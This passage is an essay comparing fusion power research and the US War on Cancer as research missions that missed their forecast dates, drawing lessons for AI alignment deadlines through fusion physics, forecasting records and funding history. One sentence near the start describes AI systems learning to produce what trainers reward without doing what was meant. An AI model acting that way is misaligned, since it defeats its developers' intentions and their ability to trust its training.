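# Fusion energy and the War on Cancer: what two research missions that missed their dates say about AI alignment deadlines

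## Why compare AI alignment with fusion and cancer research?

Controlled nuclear fusion and the American War on Cancer are two long research efforts in which governments paid scientists to solve a stated practical problem. In both, prominent people predicted breakthroughs by specific dates and were wrong, though both fields have still advanced a great deal. People who work on AI alignment also face a deadline, and the two older efforts offer some evidence on how far money and urgency can speed up work on a hard problem.

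Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases a large amount of energy. In stars, it turns hydrogen into helium. On Earth, physicists have to heat the fuel, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, to around a hundred million degrees. This makes it a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, which they must keep dense enough for long enough that the reactions release more energy than the heating took. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976), the program plan of the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), lists the reasons for trying: a nearly inexhaustible fuel supply from the oceans, no combustion products, no possibility of a runaway reaction, and less radioactive waste than a fission plant leaves. ERDA wanted power stations that could compete on price. Laboratories have produced fusion many times since, but no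 device has yet produced more electricity than it consumes, according to an April 2026 article in The Spokesman-Review, *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the campaign that began when President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on December 23, 1971. The word "war" did not come from the legislation. *Changing the paradigm in the cancer war* (Cazap, 2013) describes the campaign's aim as eradicating cancer as a major cause of death. Eleven months before signing the Act, Nixon asked Congress in his *State of the Union Address* (1971) for an extra $100 million and for the kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". The Act gave the director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal cancer research agency, broad authority to plan a national program (National Cancer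 Institute, *National Cancer Act of 1971*).

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing rules for their behavior, so a system can learn to produce what its trainers reward without doing what they meant. An alignment deadline is the date by which alignment methods must work because AI systems that need them will exist. Alignment researchers do not choose this date, because it depends on how fast other people, often in the same companies, build more capable systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the field has far fewer people than outsiders suppose and that its research is "very much not on track",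 but that the problem is solvable if people organize themselves.

### Mission research and crash programs

Mission research is funded and organized by a sponsor to reach a stated practical goal, rather than to follow scientific curiosity. Policy writers use the word "mission" loosely, and OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* lists the lack of a clear definition among the field's problems. The famous examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo program, which landed people on the moon. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, treat these two as unusual cases in a much wider class that includes publicly funded research on defense, farming, health and energy. Manhattan and Apollo each aimed at one technical capability, the agency that paid for the work was also the customer, and the program was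 over once the technology worked. A fusion plant, by contrast, has to appeal to electric utilities that already own other plants, and a cancer treatment has to get through trials and then reach patients. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) contains a similar caution about energy research, which aims for commercial viability, a goal that the bomb and the moon landing never had.

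A crash program is mission research that a sponsor gives unusually large funds and priority so that it finishes by an early date. The expression spread during the Second World War, when the American armed services ordered small batches of hand-built radar sets on a "crash" basis, outside normal procurement. Gross and Sampat (2021) argue that the sponsors of wartime research were right to have different priorities than ordinary research funders. These sponsors wanted speed, coordination, and several attempts at the same problem in case some failed. The medical part of the wartime effort gave the Allies mass-produced penicillin, antimalarial drugs and a flu vaccine.

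A research effort can be described as a crash program without having the funding or deadline of one. Nixon compared the effort to cure cancer with splitting the atom and landing on the moon, and new money followed, but he set no finishing date. The dispute about why American fusion research ran late is partly about whether it ever had crash-program funding.

Alignment planners have reason to study missions that missed their dates, because their own problem is hard, their funding has been rising, and they may have to finish by a certain year. People already compare alignment with past missions when they argue about its funding. Some want a Manhattan Project for alignment, because a huge budget might solve a problem on which a small one has made little progress. Others reply with the War on Cancer, or argue that a funder who cannot recognize good alignment research will pay for something else.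 Foray and colleagues found that discussion of research policy in general showed little awareness of any mission programs except Manhattan and Apollo. Both reached their goals, so a planner who studies only them learns nothing about how such efforts run late. Fusion and cancer research help to correct for this, but people remember them partly because they were late, and two cases picked for lateness cannot show how often missions in general miss their dates.

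### Promises, conditional forecasts and targets

A date attached to a research goal may be a promise, a conditional forecast or a target meant to motivate. People often confuse the three, and sometimes the person who gave the date does too.

A promise commits somebody to deliver. In May 2023 the fusion company Helion (2023) announced an agreement to supply Microsoft with electricity from its first power plant. The announcement was worded cautiously, saying that the plant was "expected" to be online by 2028 and would "target" 50 megawatts or more after a one-year ramp-up. The contract is firmer. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, told The Spokesman-Review that the company has to pay Microsoft penalties if it fails. He also said that the company was on track and that he worried about it. In September 2026 Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported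 that Helion had begun to hedge on its timeline. A week later Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, reported new investment alongside uncertainty about the Microsoft date, which has not yet passed.

A conditional forecast is a date that holds only under stated conditions, such as a budget. ERDA's planners made one in 1976 when they put a demonstration fusion reactor at around 1990 with maximum effort, in the late 1990s with an aggressive program, and possibly never with funding at an arbitrary level. People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat such forecasts. In February 1968, the fusion scientist David Rose told *Science News* that full-scale development could begin within five years, and that fusion might then need another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. If development began at the end of those five years, fusion would reach the grid between 1993 and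 2003, and any delay in starting would push that back. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints the item, which was headed "Power within 30 years".

A target set to motivate is a date a leader picks to focus effort, whether or not it is the most likely date. In February 2003, Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), announced a "challenge goal" of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. "I don't have a crystal ball", he said in an interview for The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003), "but I do believe we can make the commitment."

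So far this is clearly a target, but von Eschenbach also defended the date as feasible, which made it sound like a forecast. In *2015*, an interview with Miller (2003), he compared the growth of cancer knowledge to a penny that doubles every day for a month. He cited the number of published papers on cancer as one strong indicator of this growth, with about 130,000 by 1971 and almost 1.5 million by 2003. That is roughly three and a half doublings in 32 years, or one every nine years. At that rate, the number of papers would have grown about two and a half times by 2015. The number of papers is also a poor measure of how many patients are kept alive, so the growth argument gave the date very little support.

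Other people then treated the target as a schedule. Von Eschenbach (2005) recounts in *Director's Update* that Senator Arlen Specter asked in April 2005 what it would take to reach the goal five years sooner. Nearly three years after the announcement, in the National Cancer Institute's *A Glimpse of Things to Come*, von Eschenbach described the underlying commitment as a pledge to accelerate the pace of progress, which is much easier to keep and much harder to check than a pledge to meet the target.

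Robert Cook-Deegan, a science historian, told The Cancer Letter in 2003 that the optimistic statements of 1971 had done little harm and no good. But he called promises of this kind "a dangerous game", because an institution that fails to keep them loses credibility and with it some political influence. The two NCI directors before von Eschenbach had set no deadlines for curing cancer.

### How to judge a missed date

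To judge a missed date fairly, we need to know what the goal was, when it was supposed to be met, what conditions were attached, and who said so. People can get any of these details wrong when they retell the story.

Who made the promise is the easiest detail to get wrong. According to *Tumor Cell Communications as Promising Supramolecular Targets for Cancer Chemotherapy*, Nixon promised a cure within five years and half as many new cancer cases by 2000. The passage on cancer in his State of the Union address contains no date. When he signed the National Cancer Act, Nixon (1971), in *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, called biomedical research "a notoriously uncertain enterprise" whose rate of progress nobody could predict with confidence. These are the two places where one would most expect to find the five-year promise, if he made it. It more likely originated in Congress,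 which in 1970 passed resolutions calling for a cure by the national bicentennial in 1976. The 2000 target probably comes from NCI. According to Friedman (2009), in *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control*, NCI set a goal in 1986 of halving the cancer death rate by 2000. That goal concerned deaths rather than new cases, and NCI set it twelve years after Nixon left office.

How a goal is defined determines whether anyone can check it. NCI's goal for the death rate could be checked against a number, and Friedman writes that by the mid-1990s it was apparent that NCI would not reach it. Von Eschenbach's goal was looser. He told Miller that it meant eliminating some cancers and controlling the rest, so that people lived with the disease as they do with diabetes, rather than curing cancer. Cook-Deegan objected that eliminating the suffering would require either preventing all cancers or treating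 them all effectively, which would be much the same as eliminating cancer. Even on von Eschenbach's looser reading, NCI plainly missed the date.

A deadline can also allow more time than it appears to. Under the terms Helion announced, a plant that came online in 2028 would have another year to reach 50 megawatts.

Conditions matter most for forecasts that depend on a budget. Suppose a planner forecasts a reactor "by 2000 if the budget is X", but the budget turns out to be half of X and 2000 passes with no reactor. The missed date alone can't show whether the planner was right or hopelessly optimistic at any budget, because the program never received X. Establishing what the budget was also takes some care. The Nixon Foundation's *Nixon Devotes Nationwide Effort to Finding Cancer Cure* (2015) gives an approved $400 million for the cancer program's first fiscal year, while Nixon's signing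 statement puts the operating level for the same year at $337.5 million.

A missed date shows that an expected breakthrough did not arrive, but a claim that the field made no progress needs separate evidence. Writers on cancer often confuse the lack of a breakthrough with a lack of progress. *Tumor Cell Communications as Promising Supramolecular Targets for Cancer Chemotherapy* simply calls the war lost. *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* cites a *Nature* editorial that credits the Act with tremendous advances, then describes the same half century as one of recurrent failures in therapy, partly because cancer is still the second-leading cause of death in the United States. Cancer held the same rank in 1970, but its rank also depends on deaths from other diseases, so it could kill a much smaller share of people each year and still rank second.

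The evidence of progress is better for particular cancers. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, doctors can now cure metastatic melanoma, a skin cancer that has spread through the body, in more than half of cases, and can cure testicular cancer, leukemia and lymphoma even after they have spread. Memorial Sloan Kettering is a cancer hospital, and its board member Benno Schmidt chaired the panel that drew up the framework of the Act, so it has reasons to think well of the program. Still, its claims are about specific diseases, and if they are right, research has made progress without producing a general cure. Fusion research has also made progress without reaching its goal. Helion's latest prototype has reached 150 million degrees Celsius, and the company says commercial operation requires 250 to 300 million.

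### Two rival readings

One explanation for why the breakthroughs did not come on time is that researchers knew roughly what they had to build and test, but their sponsors paid for too little of it. The other is that more money could not have produced the missing knowledge in time, because nobody yet understood the problem well enough to know what to pay for.

ERDA's planners listed both funding and physics results among the things that would set the pace of fusion. In May 1971, Nixon conceded in *Statement Urging Congressional Action To Implement a National Cancer Program* that "money alone will not be enough", but he went on to discuss how to organize the work, not gaps in biology. Schmidt was more direct in 1995, recalling of cancer and other diseases that "we didn't know what any of those things were", and that basic research had to come before any hope of a cure. Craig Thompson, then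 the head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, said that NASA's engineers had all the physics they needed when they planned the Apollo moon landings, while cancer researchers lacked the equivalent biology.

The second reading does not imply that the money was wasted. Thompson credits the Act with funding the tools of cell and molecular biology that later treatments depend on. The money produced knowledge over about fifty years, and for anyone with a deadline, the question is whether more money, or the same amount spent differently, would have produced it in ten. Scientists and politicians have long disagreed about this. According to Foray and colleagues, members of Congress and disease advocacy groups have wanted the National Institutes of Health, NCI's parent agency, to spend more on promising treatments, while many biomedical researchers have held that it is nearly impossible to find a cure for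 a disease that nobody understands.

The two readings predict different things. If money was the obstacle, progress should have sped up when budgets rose and slowed when they fell, and the missing pieces should mostly be machines or trials that researchers had proposed but could not afford. If knowledge was the obstacle, even a large budget increase should not have been enough to meet the date, and the decisive advances should have come from work the original planners had not included.

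## How wrong were the fusion forecasts, and what stood in the way?

The best-known early forecast of fusion power was for 1975. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy program, made it in Geneva on August 8, 1955 (Governance Now, *Homi Bhabha*), in an opening address at the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Gateway House, an Indian foreign-policy institute, quotes him as saying that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. Read narrowly, this predicts only a laboratory result, but Bhabha added that it would solve the world's energy problems forever, and reporters took him to mean electricity. According to Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955), he insisted that he was being conservative and that fusion power might come sooner. No fusion power plant exists in late 2026, so he was wrong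 by at least 51 years.

Others in Geneva were more careful. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project and expected uranium to remain the standard reactor fuel for some time unless an unforeseen breakthrough came early. Bhabha had no reactor design to base his date on. He mentioned particle accelerators and shaped charges of TNT as ways to heat the fuel.

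David Rose's 1968 forecast implied that fusion would reach the grid between 1993 and 2003, which was at least 23 years too early. When Temming revisited the forecast fifty years later, optimists expected the first plants no earlier than 2040, which was again more than twenty years away.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) assembled a larger collection in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, with 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that gave a number of years until fusion. Some of the forecast dates have passed or are about to. A 2016 paper put commercial fusion electricity "probably" ten years away, which means this year. In 1989 a federal review committee forecast large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later, and that forecast has held up well. In both the 2005 and 2012 editions of one popular book, a plant could be feeding the grid "within 30 years",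 so the forecast date moved seven years later between editions.

Takeda and his coauthors fitted curves to these numbers and concluded that the old joke about fusion always being 30 years away is wrong. Their curve put a first power-producing plant 19.3 years away three decades before they wrote, 28.3 years away two decades before, 27.8 one decade before, and 17.8 at the time of writing. A reader who sees the data might fairly put little weight on this conclusion.

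About a dozen of the 45 entries only repeat the joke that fusion is always some fixed number of years away. One entry records a 50-year forecast from a 2011 book whose author wanted to "dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away". Takeda and colleagues defend including such entries on the ground that people who repeat the joke probably share its pessimism. That may be true, but repeating the joke still isn't forecasting when fusion will arrive.

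Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, draw straight lines through a plot of forecasts made from 1986 to 2025 and reach the opposite conclusion, that a conventional magnetic reactor will not arrive in the foreseeable future. The forecasts come from Takeda's collection, from a 2025 paper on the research plan of ITER (the international reactor experiment under construction in France), and from a 2024 survey of fusion's readiness.

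The two papers disagree more about which line to fit than about the data. In Takeda's straight-line fits, the expected wait shrinks by about three months a year for a demonstration plant and about five months a year for a commercial one. If those lines continued, the wait would reach zero around 2100. But neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only the curved fits, which peak in the 2000s and then fall, pass the usual significance test. Both sides also have interests at stake. Rafelski and Steinmetz are outspoken critics of magnetic fusion, and Rafelski declares patents on rival concepts, while Takeda co-founded a fusion engineering company.

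Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, offered a different rule. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), a letter to Physics Today, he recalled that the reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on. Published forecasts fit this rule only loosely. Rose's forecast implied a wait of 25 to 35 years when the programs were less than 20 years old, and many recent forecasts imply a wait of less than 20 years, though the programs are now about 70 years old.

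His explanation is more useful than the rule. Until a technology leaves its exploratory stage, he argued, optimism can shape predictions more than hard facts do. People once told the same 30-year joke about electric rocket engines, which now fly on hundreds of spacecraft, and Turchi credits quick, frequent tests for the difference. Fusion experiments have mostly been too large and expensive to repeat that way. (He works for a company called Compact Fusion Systems, so he has a reason to favor small machines.)

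### Heat, confinement and the triple product

Deuterium and tritium nuclei both carry a positive charge, so they repel each other. They fuse only when they collide fast enough to get within range of the short-range force that binds nuclei. Quantum tunneling helps by occasionally letting a particle through a barrier it lacks the energy to overcome. Heating the fuel makes its particles move faster. Physicists give plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Deuterium-tritium fuel is easiest to ignite at roughly 10 to 20 keV.

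Even at these temperatures, most collisions scatter the nuclei without fusing them. The fuel therefore has to stay hot and together while its particles collide many times. No solid container can hold it this way, because contact with a wall cools the plasma and damages the wall.

Magnetic confinement works because charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines. Bending the field into a ring removes the ends through which particles would otherwise leave. A simple ring still leaks because its field is stronger on the inside than on the outside, which makes particles drift out. Designers cancel the drift by twisting the field. A stellarator does this with external coils, while a tokamak gets much of the twist from a current in the plasma. Collisions and turbulence still carry heat outward. Inertial confinement needs no lasting container because it crushes a small pellet so quickly that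 the fuel burns before it can fly apart.

Each deuterium-tritium reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy and, because it is charged, stays in the plasma and heats it. The neutron has no charge, so it escapes with the rest of the energy. A magnetically confined plasma ignites when heating from the helium nuclei is enough on its own to replace the heat the plasma loses.

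The condition for this takes a few lines of algebra. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic meter, half of them deuterium and half tritium, and T the temperature in energy units. Reactions then occur at a rate of n²⟨σv⟩/4 per cubic meter, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature. Each reaction leaves an energy E (3,500 keV) in the helium nucleus. The plasma holds thermal energy of 3nT per cubic meter, counting both nuclei and electrons, and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ. Here τ is the energy confinement time, or how long the plasma's heat would last at the current rate of loss. Setting heating equal to losses and rearranging gives

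nTτ = 12T² / (⟨σv⟩E)

The left side is the triple product, which is density times temperature times energy confinement time. At 15 keV, ⟨σv⟩ is about 2.7×10⁻²² cubic meters per second, so the right side comes to about 3×10²¹ keV·s/m³. A plasma with 10²⁰ particles per cubic meter, at 15 keV, with a confinement time of 2 seconds, would just reach that value, since 10²⁰ × 15 × 2 = 3×10²¹. This plasma is about 250,000 times thinner than air. Real machines need a somewhat higher triple product because this calculation leaves out radiation and impurities.

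John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out conditions of this kind in December 1955, four months after Bhabha gave his date. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, point out that Lawson was asking what a useful reactor would need, and that he chose an energy gain of 2 rather than ignition. They track experiments by triple product and by scientific energy gain (Q), the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel or target. Q excludes the electricity used to run the machine.

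### Leaks, a false alarm and the tokamak

The first surprise was how badly magnetic fields held plasma. In the simplest theory, particles cross the field only when they collide, so doubling the field cuts losses to a quarter, and a hotter plasma leaks less. Experiments at Princeton and elsewhere in the 1950s lost plasma far faster, at close to the rate predicted by a rule that the physicist David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s from work on electric arcs. Under Bohm's rule, doubling the field only halves the losses, and heating the plasma makes them worse. A reactor with such losses would have had to be impractically large.

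As late as 1969, Princeton's Model C stellarator held its energy for about a ten-thousandth of a second. Its triple product was 10¹⁴, 30 million times too low for ignition.

ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, seemed for a few months to have avoided the problem. It drove a large current through deuterium gas, and the current's own magnetic field squeezed the plasma. In 1957 the machine began to give off neutrons, as a fusing plasma should. At a press conference in January 1958, Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90 percent certain that the neutrons came from thermonuclear fusion, meaning fusion caused by the heat of the plasma as a whole. Newspapers treated this as a British triumph.

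Other Harwell scientists then measured the neutrons' energies and found that they varied with direction, which would not happen in a uniformly hot plasma. Instabilities had accelerated a small share of the nuclei, which produced the neutrons while the rest of the plasma stayed much cooler. Harwell withdrew the claim in May 1958. The team had announced a temperature of about 5 million degrees, but Wurzel and Hsu list it as 0.09 keV, or about 1 million degrees.

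That episode made physicists suspicious of good results. In August 1968, six months after Rose's forecast, the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich reported that the T-3 tokamak in Moscow had heated the electrons in its plasma to around 1 keV and held the plasma's energy many times longer than Bohm's rule predicted. Western researchers doubted the measurements, so Artsimovich invited a British team to bring its own equipment. The team shone a laser through the plasma and measured how much the moving electrons spread the light's wavelengths, which gives the electrons' temperature directly. In 1969 the team confirmed the Soviet result.

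Princeton rebuilt Model C as a tokamak within months. By 1972 the converted machine had reached a triple product of 2.4×10¹⁷, about 2,400 times its 1969 figure as a stellarator. The laboratory had gained more from changing the design than from years of work on the old one. This is good evidence that fusion researchers lacked knowledge in the field's first two decades, because a larger budget for Model C would mostly have paid for a better version of an inferior design. It is weaker evidence about the decades that followed.

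### The large tokamaks and the records of the 1990s

After 1969, progress became much steadier. The values in the table come from Wurzel and Hsu, except for JET's triple product, which is the product of the three columns before it.

| Machine | Year | Ion temperature (keV) | Density (per m³) | Energy confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 0.09 | 1×10²⁰ | 0.0001 | 9×10¹⁴ |
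| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.25×10¹⁹ | 0.003 | 2×10¹⁶ |
| PLT, Princeton | 1976 | 1.54 | 5.2×10¹⁹ | 0.04 | 3.2×10¹⁸ |
| Alcator C, MIT | 1984 | 1.5 | 1.5×10²¹ | 0.052 | 1.2×10²⁰ |
| TFTR, Princeton | 1995 | 43 | 6.6×10¹⁹ | 0.28 | 7.9×10²⁰ |
| JET, Britain | 1997 | 28 | 3.3×10¹⁹ | 0.51 | 4.7×10²⁰ |

The best tokamak triple product rose about 40,000-fold in the 26 years between T-3 and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), doubling roughly every 20 months. Much of this gain came from larger machines, in which heat has farther to travel before it escapes, and from more powerful heating.

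In the early 1980s, physicists were surprised to find that confinement got worse as they added heating power. Then, in 1982, a German team working on the ASDEX tokamak discovered a state that nobody had predicted, in which the edge of the plasma held heat much better and the confinement time roughly doubled. Theorists could not yet calculate turbulent losses from basic physics, so designers extrapolated from smaller machines, and this mostly worked.

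The records from that period still stand, with some qualifications. TFTR set the tokamak record for triple product on February 17, 1995, according to Wurzel and Hsu's table, though their text gives 1996. The Joint European Torus (JET) set the record for energy gain, a Q of 0.63, on October 31, 1997, when it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power.

These are two different machines, which shows a weakness of the triple product. Density and confinement time can compensate for each other, but temperature can't compensate for either. TFTR's record plasma was at 43 keV, well above the best range for deuterium-tritium fuel, and its Q was only 0.16. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that magnetizes its fuel and then compresses it, had the opposite problem. In 2018 it exceeded TFTR's triple product, but at 2.6 keV, which is far too cold to ignite.

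JET returned to deuterium-tritium fuel in 2021 and 2023 and released more energy in a single pulse than before, 59 and then 69 megajoules. Its Q was lower, at 0.33 and 0.37, but the JET team was practicing long pulses for ITER, not trying for a gain record, so the lower figures are not evidence of a setback in the physics. Still, no magnetic machine has produced as much fusion energy as its plasma received in heating, and the best gain is now 29 years old.

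### The National Ignition Facility

Laser fusion overtook magnetic fusion in energy gain in August 2021, about nine years after its deadline for ignition. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fires 192 laser beams into a gold-lined cylinder a few millimeters across. The cylinder walls give off X-rays, which heat the outside of a small capsule of deuterium and tritium inside. As the capsule's surface blows off, it pushes the rest inward, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. If the implosion is even enough, a hot spot at the center ignites and the burn spreads into the colder fuel around it.

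Livermore completed NIF in 2009 and had until the end of September 2012 to achieve ignition under the National Ignition Campaign. Its computer simulations predicted that the capsule would release roughly ten times the energy the laser put in. The laser performed about as designed, but the capsules released a few kilojoules at most, and the campaign ended without ignition. A year later the best shot released 14 kilojoules from 1.8 megajoules of laser light, a gain of less than 0.01.

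Over the following years, researchers found several causes. Small flaws on the capsule grew into ripples during the implosion and mixed shell material into the fuel, which cooled it. The thin membrane that held the capsule in place and the tube that filled it caused more disturbances. The X-rays pushed harder on some parts of the capsule than on others, so it did not stay round. Some of the laser light scattered off the gas in the cylinder instead of helping to produce X-rays. The simulations had left out or underestimated these effects, partly because Livermore had checked its codes against experiments on smaller lasers, which could not reproduce the full implosion.

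Livermore then worked through the causes one by one. In 2013 its scientists changed the laser pulse to deliver more power at the start, which made the capsule more stable but harder to compress. They later replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, used narrower fill tubes and adjusted the cylinder. The best yield rose to 53 kilojoules by 2017, 170 kilojoules in February 2021 and 1.3 megajoules that August. The August shot had a gain of 0.69, which passed JET's 0.63. Near ignition, the fuel starts to heat itself, so a small improvement in the implosion produces a large increase in yield. This sensitivity also made the results erratic, and the first attempts to repeat the August shot reached at most about half its yield.

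Whether the August 2021 shot counts as ignition depends on the definition. The hot spot had ignited and the burn had begun to spread, but in 1997 the National Academies had defined ignition as more fusion energy out than laser energy in. NIF met that standard on December 5, 2022, with 3.1 megajoules from about 2 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 1.5. On April 7, 2025, it produced 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13. The improvement has not been steady. A shot in November 2024 had a lower gain than one nine months earlier. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's fusion institute, counted ten ignitions by May 2026.

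The April 2025 yield was still the record in November 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). The report describes a new capsule that addresses one of the old problems. Livermore adds tungsten to the diamond shell to keep X-rays from heating the fuel too early. In earlier capsules the tungsten sat in a layer with sharp edges, and simulations showed these edges could set off mixing. In the new capsules the tungsten content rises and falls gradually, and two shots with them gave up to 2.2 times the yield of the closest comparable shot with the old design.

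Researchers have also begun to use ignition as a tool. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) describes a summer 2025 shot for which a team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory cut windows in the cylinder to let X-rays out for weapons research. The windows could have spoiled the implosion, but the shot still yielded 2.4 megajoules.

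NIF's missed date is hard to blame on a lack of money. The sponsor had paid for the machine and the laser worked, but the simulations were wrong about the target. But nobody could have found most of these faults without the full-size laser that the money bought, and finding them then took ten years.

NIF's gain also disappears when measured against the electricity the shot consumed. John Holdren, a physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, estimates in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026) that the record 8.6 megajoules could at best have become 5 megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth of what the shot consumed. This implies that the shot consumed around 400 megajoules, of which only 2.1 reached the target as laser light.

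This gap exists partly because NIF was designed to provide data for nuclear weapons research, so its designers had little reason to make the laser efficient. But a more efficient laser would not close the gap alone. If a laser turned 10 percent of its electricity into light and the plant turned 40 percent of its fusion heat into electricity, the target would need a gain of 25, about six times NIF's record, just to power the laser.

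JET was also far short of true breakeven. Its 2023 record pulse averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power over six seconds while the site drew about 500 megawatts. Holdren estimates that the fusion power would have generated about 7 megawatts of electricity, about one-seventieth of what the site drew.

### From a gain record to a power plant

A power plant also has to make its own tritium, which barely exists in nature and decays with a half-life of 12.3 years. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a plant supplying one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms of it a year. By their figures, JET stored 90 grams, which such a plant would burn in about five hours.

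The plan is to surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so a plant that loses any neutrons or tritium will run short of tritium unless it adds a material that multiplies neutrons. Rafelski and Steinmetz say a plant must produce at least 1.05 tritium nuclei for each one it burns. The lithium layer must also let engineers extract the heat and must cover nearly the whole plasma, because neutrons fly off in every direction. Arianna Gleason of SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory told Gizmodo that nobody has demonstrated tritium breeding and recycling at the rates a commercial plant would need.

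The neutrons also damage the machine. They weaken structural materials and make most metals radioactive, so operators might have to replace parts often and would have to do much of the work by remote control. Holdren, who chaired the 1989 review committee, thinks frequent replacement could make a plant uneconomic. Rafelski and Steinmetz go further and claim that a large deuterium-tritium plant would almost certainly be dirtier than any fission reactor, but they are arguing for a different kind of fusion. Still, the usual description of fusion as clean leaves out the tritium and the radioactive metal.

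Continuous operation is another large step. JET's record pulse lasted six seconds, while a power station has to run for months. NIF manages about two shots a day, and a laser plant would need around ten a second, more than 400,000 times as many. Each shot would destroy a target, and Holdren recalls that targets cost around $10,000 each when he last checked. He credits NIF's best shot with 5 megajoules of electricity, which would sell for about 14 cents at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

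Even a working fusion plant might not produce cheap electricity. Fusion fuel costs very little, but so does uranium, and most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building and maintaining the plant. Holdren says every study he took part in found that it would be hard for fusion to undercut fission. He thinks the remaining problems together are not much easier than reaching energy breakeven was, and he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

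Fusion researchers disagree about which obstacle is the largest. Gleason says it is materials, while Takeda says it is getting all the parts of a plant to work together. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded Terra Fusion, expects that within about ten years a machine will produce more energy than all its equipment uses. He blames the delays on government funding, which he says "was never enough".

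## Was fusion late because it was underfunded?

People who blame fusion's delay on money can cite forecasts from July 1976, each tied to a budget. Because Congress and the White House would decide how much to spend, planners at ERDA, the federal energy research agency, drew up five funding paths, called Logics. They estimated when each would lead to a demonstration reactor, a plant that industry could readily scale up to commercial size. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from fiscal year 1978 until that reactor starts up.

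| Funding path | Spending rule | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I, level of effort | An arbitrary sum, spent on basic understanding | Possibly never | No total given | No total given |
| Logic II, moderately expanding | New projects wait until money is available | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| Logic III, aggressive | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
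| Logic IV, accelerated | Many problems tackled in parallel, with money a secondary limit | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| Logic V, maximum effective effort | All reasonable requests met immediately | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

The averages don't show how steeply yearly spending would rise. Under Logic III, the planners' reference case, it would rise from $410 million in 1978 to $715 million in 1983 and peak at $1,041 million in 1995, during construction of the demonstration reactor. Under Logic II, spending would start at $303 million and not pass $800 million until 1999. Under Logic IV, it would pass $1 billion in 1984 and peak at $1,329 million in 1990.

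Up to a point, a faster program was cheaper, because it had fewer years of salaries and running costs. Logic IV had the lowest total cost and would finish twelve years before Logic II. Logic V would finish only three years before Logic IV and cost $5.4 billion more.

The planners expected the Logic III budget to pay for three prototype or ignition test reactors, one engineering test facility, two experimental power reactors and the demonstration plant. The United States has built none of the seven, as one would expect if lack of money was the obstacle.

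### The money that did not come

The government fell behind Logic III almost at once. *Fusion* (1979), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, reports that the fusion program received 7 percent less than its managers requested for fiscal 1977 and 28 percent less for 1978. The managers protected physics and cut reactor engineering by 22 percent in the first year and 33 percent in the second. They told the auditors that they would miss the Logic III dates.

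In October 1980, Congress declared in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* that progress in fusion was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". The Act set a deadline of 1990 for an engineering test device and a goal of a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. It called for funding to double within seven years, before inflation, with increases of 25 percent in both 1982 and 1983.

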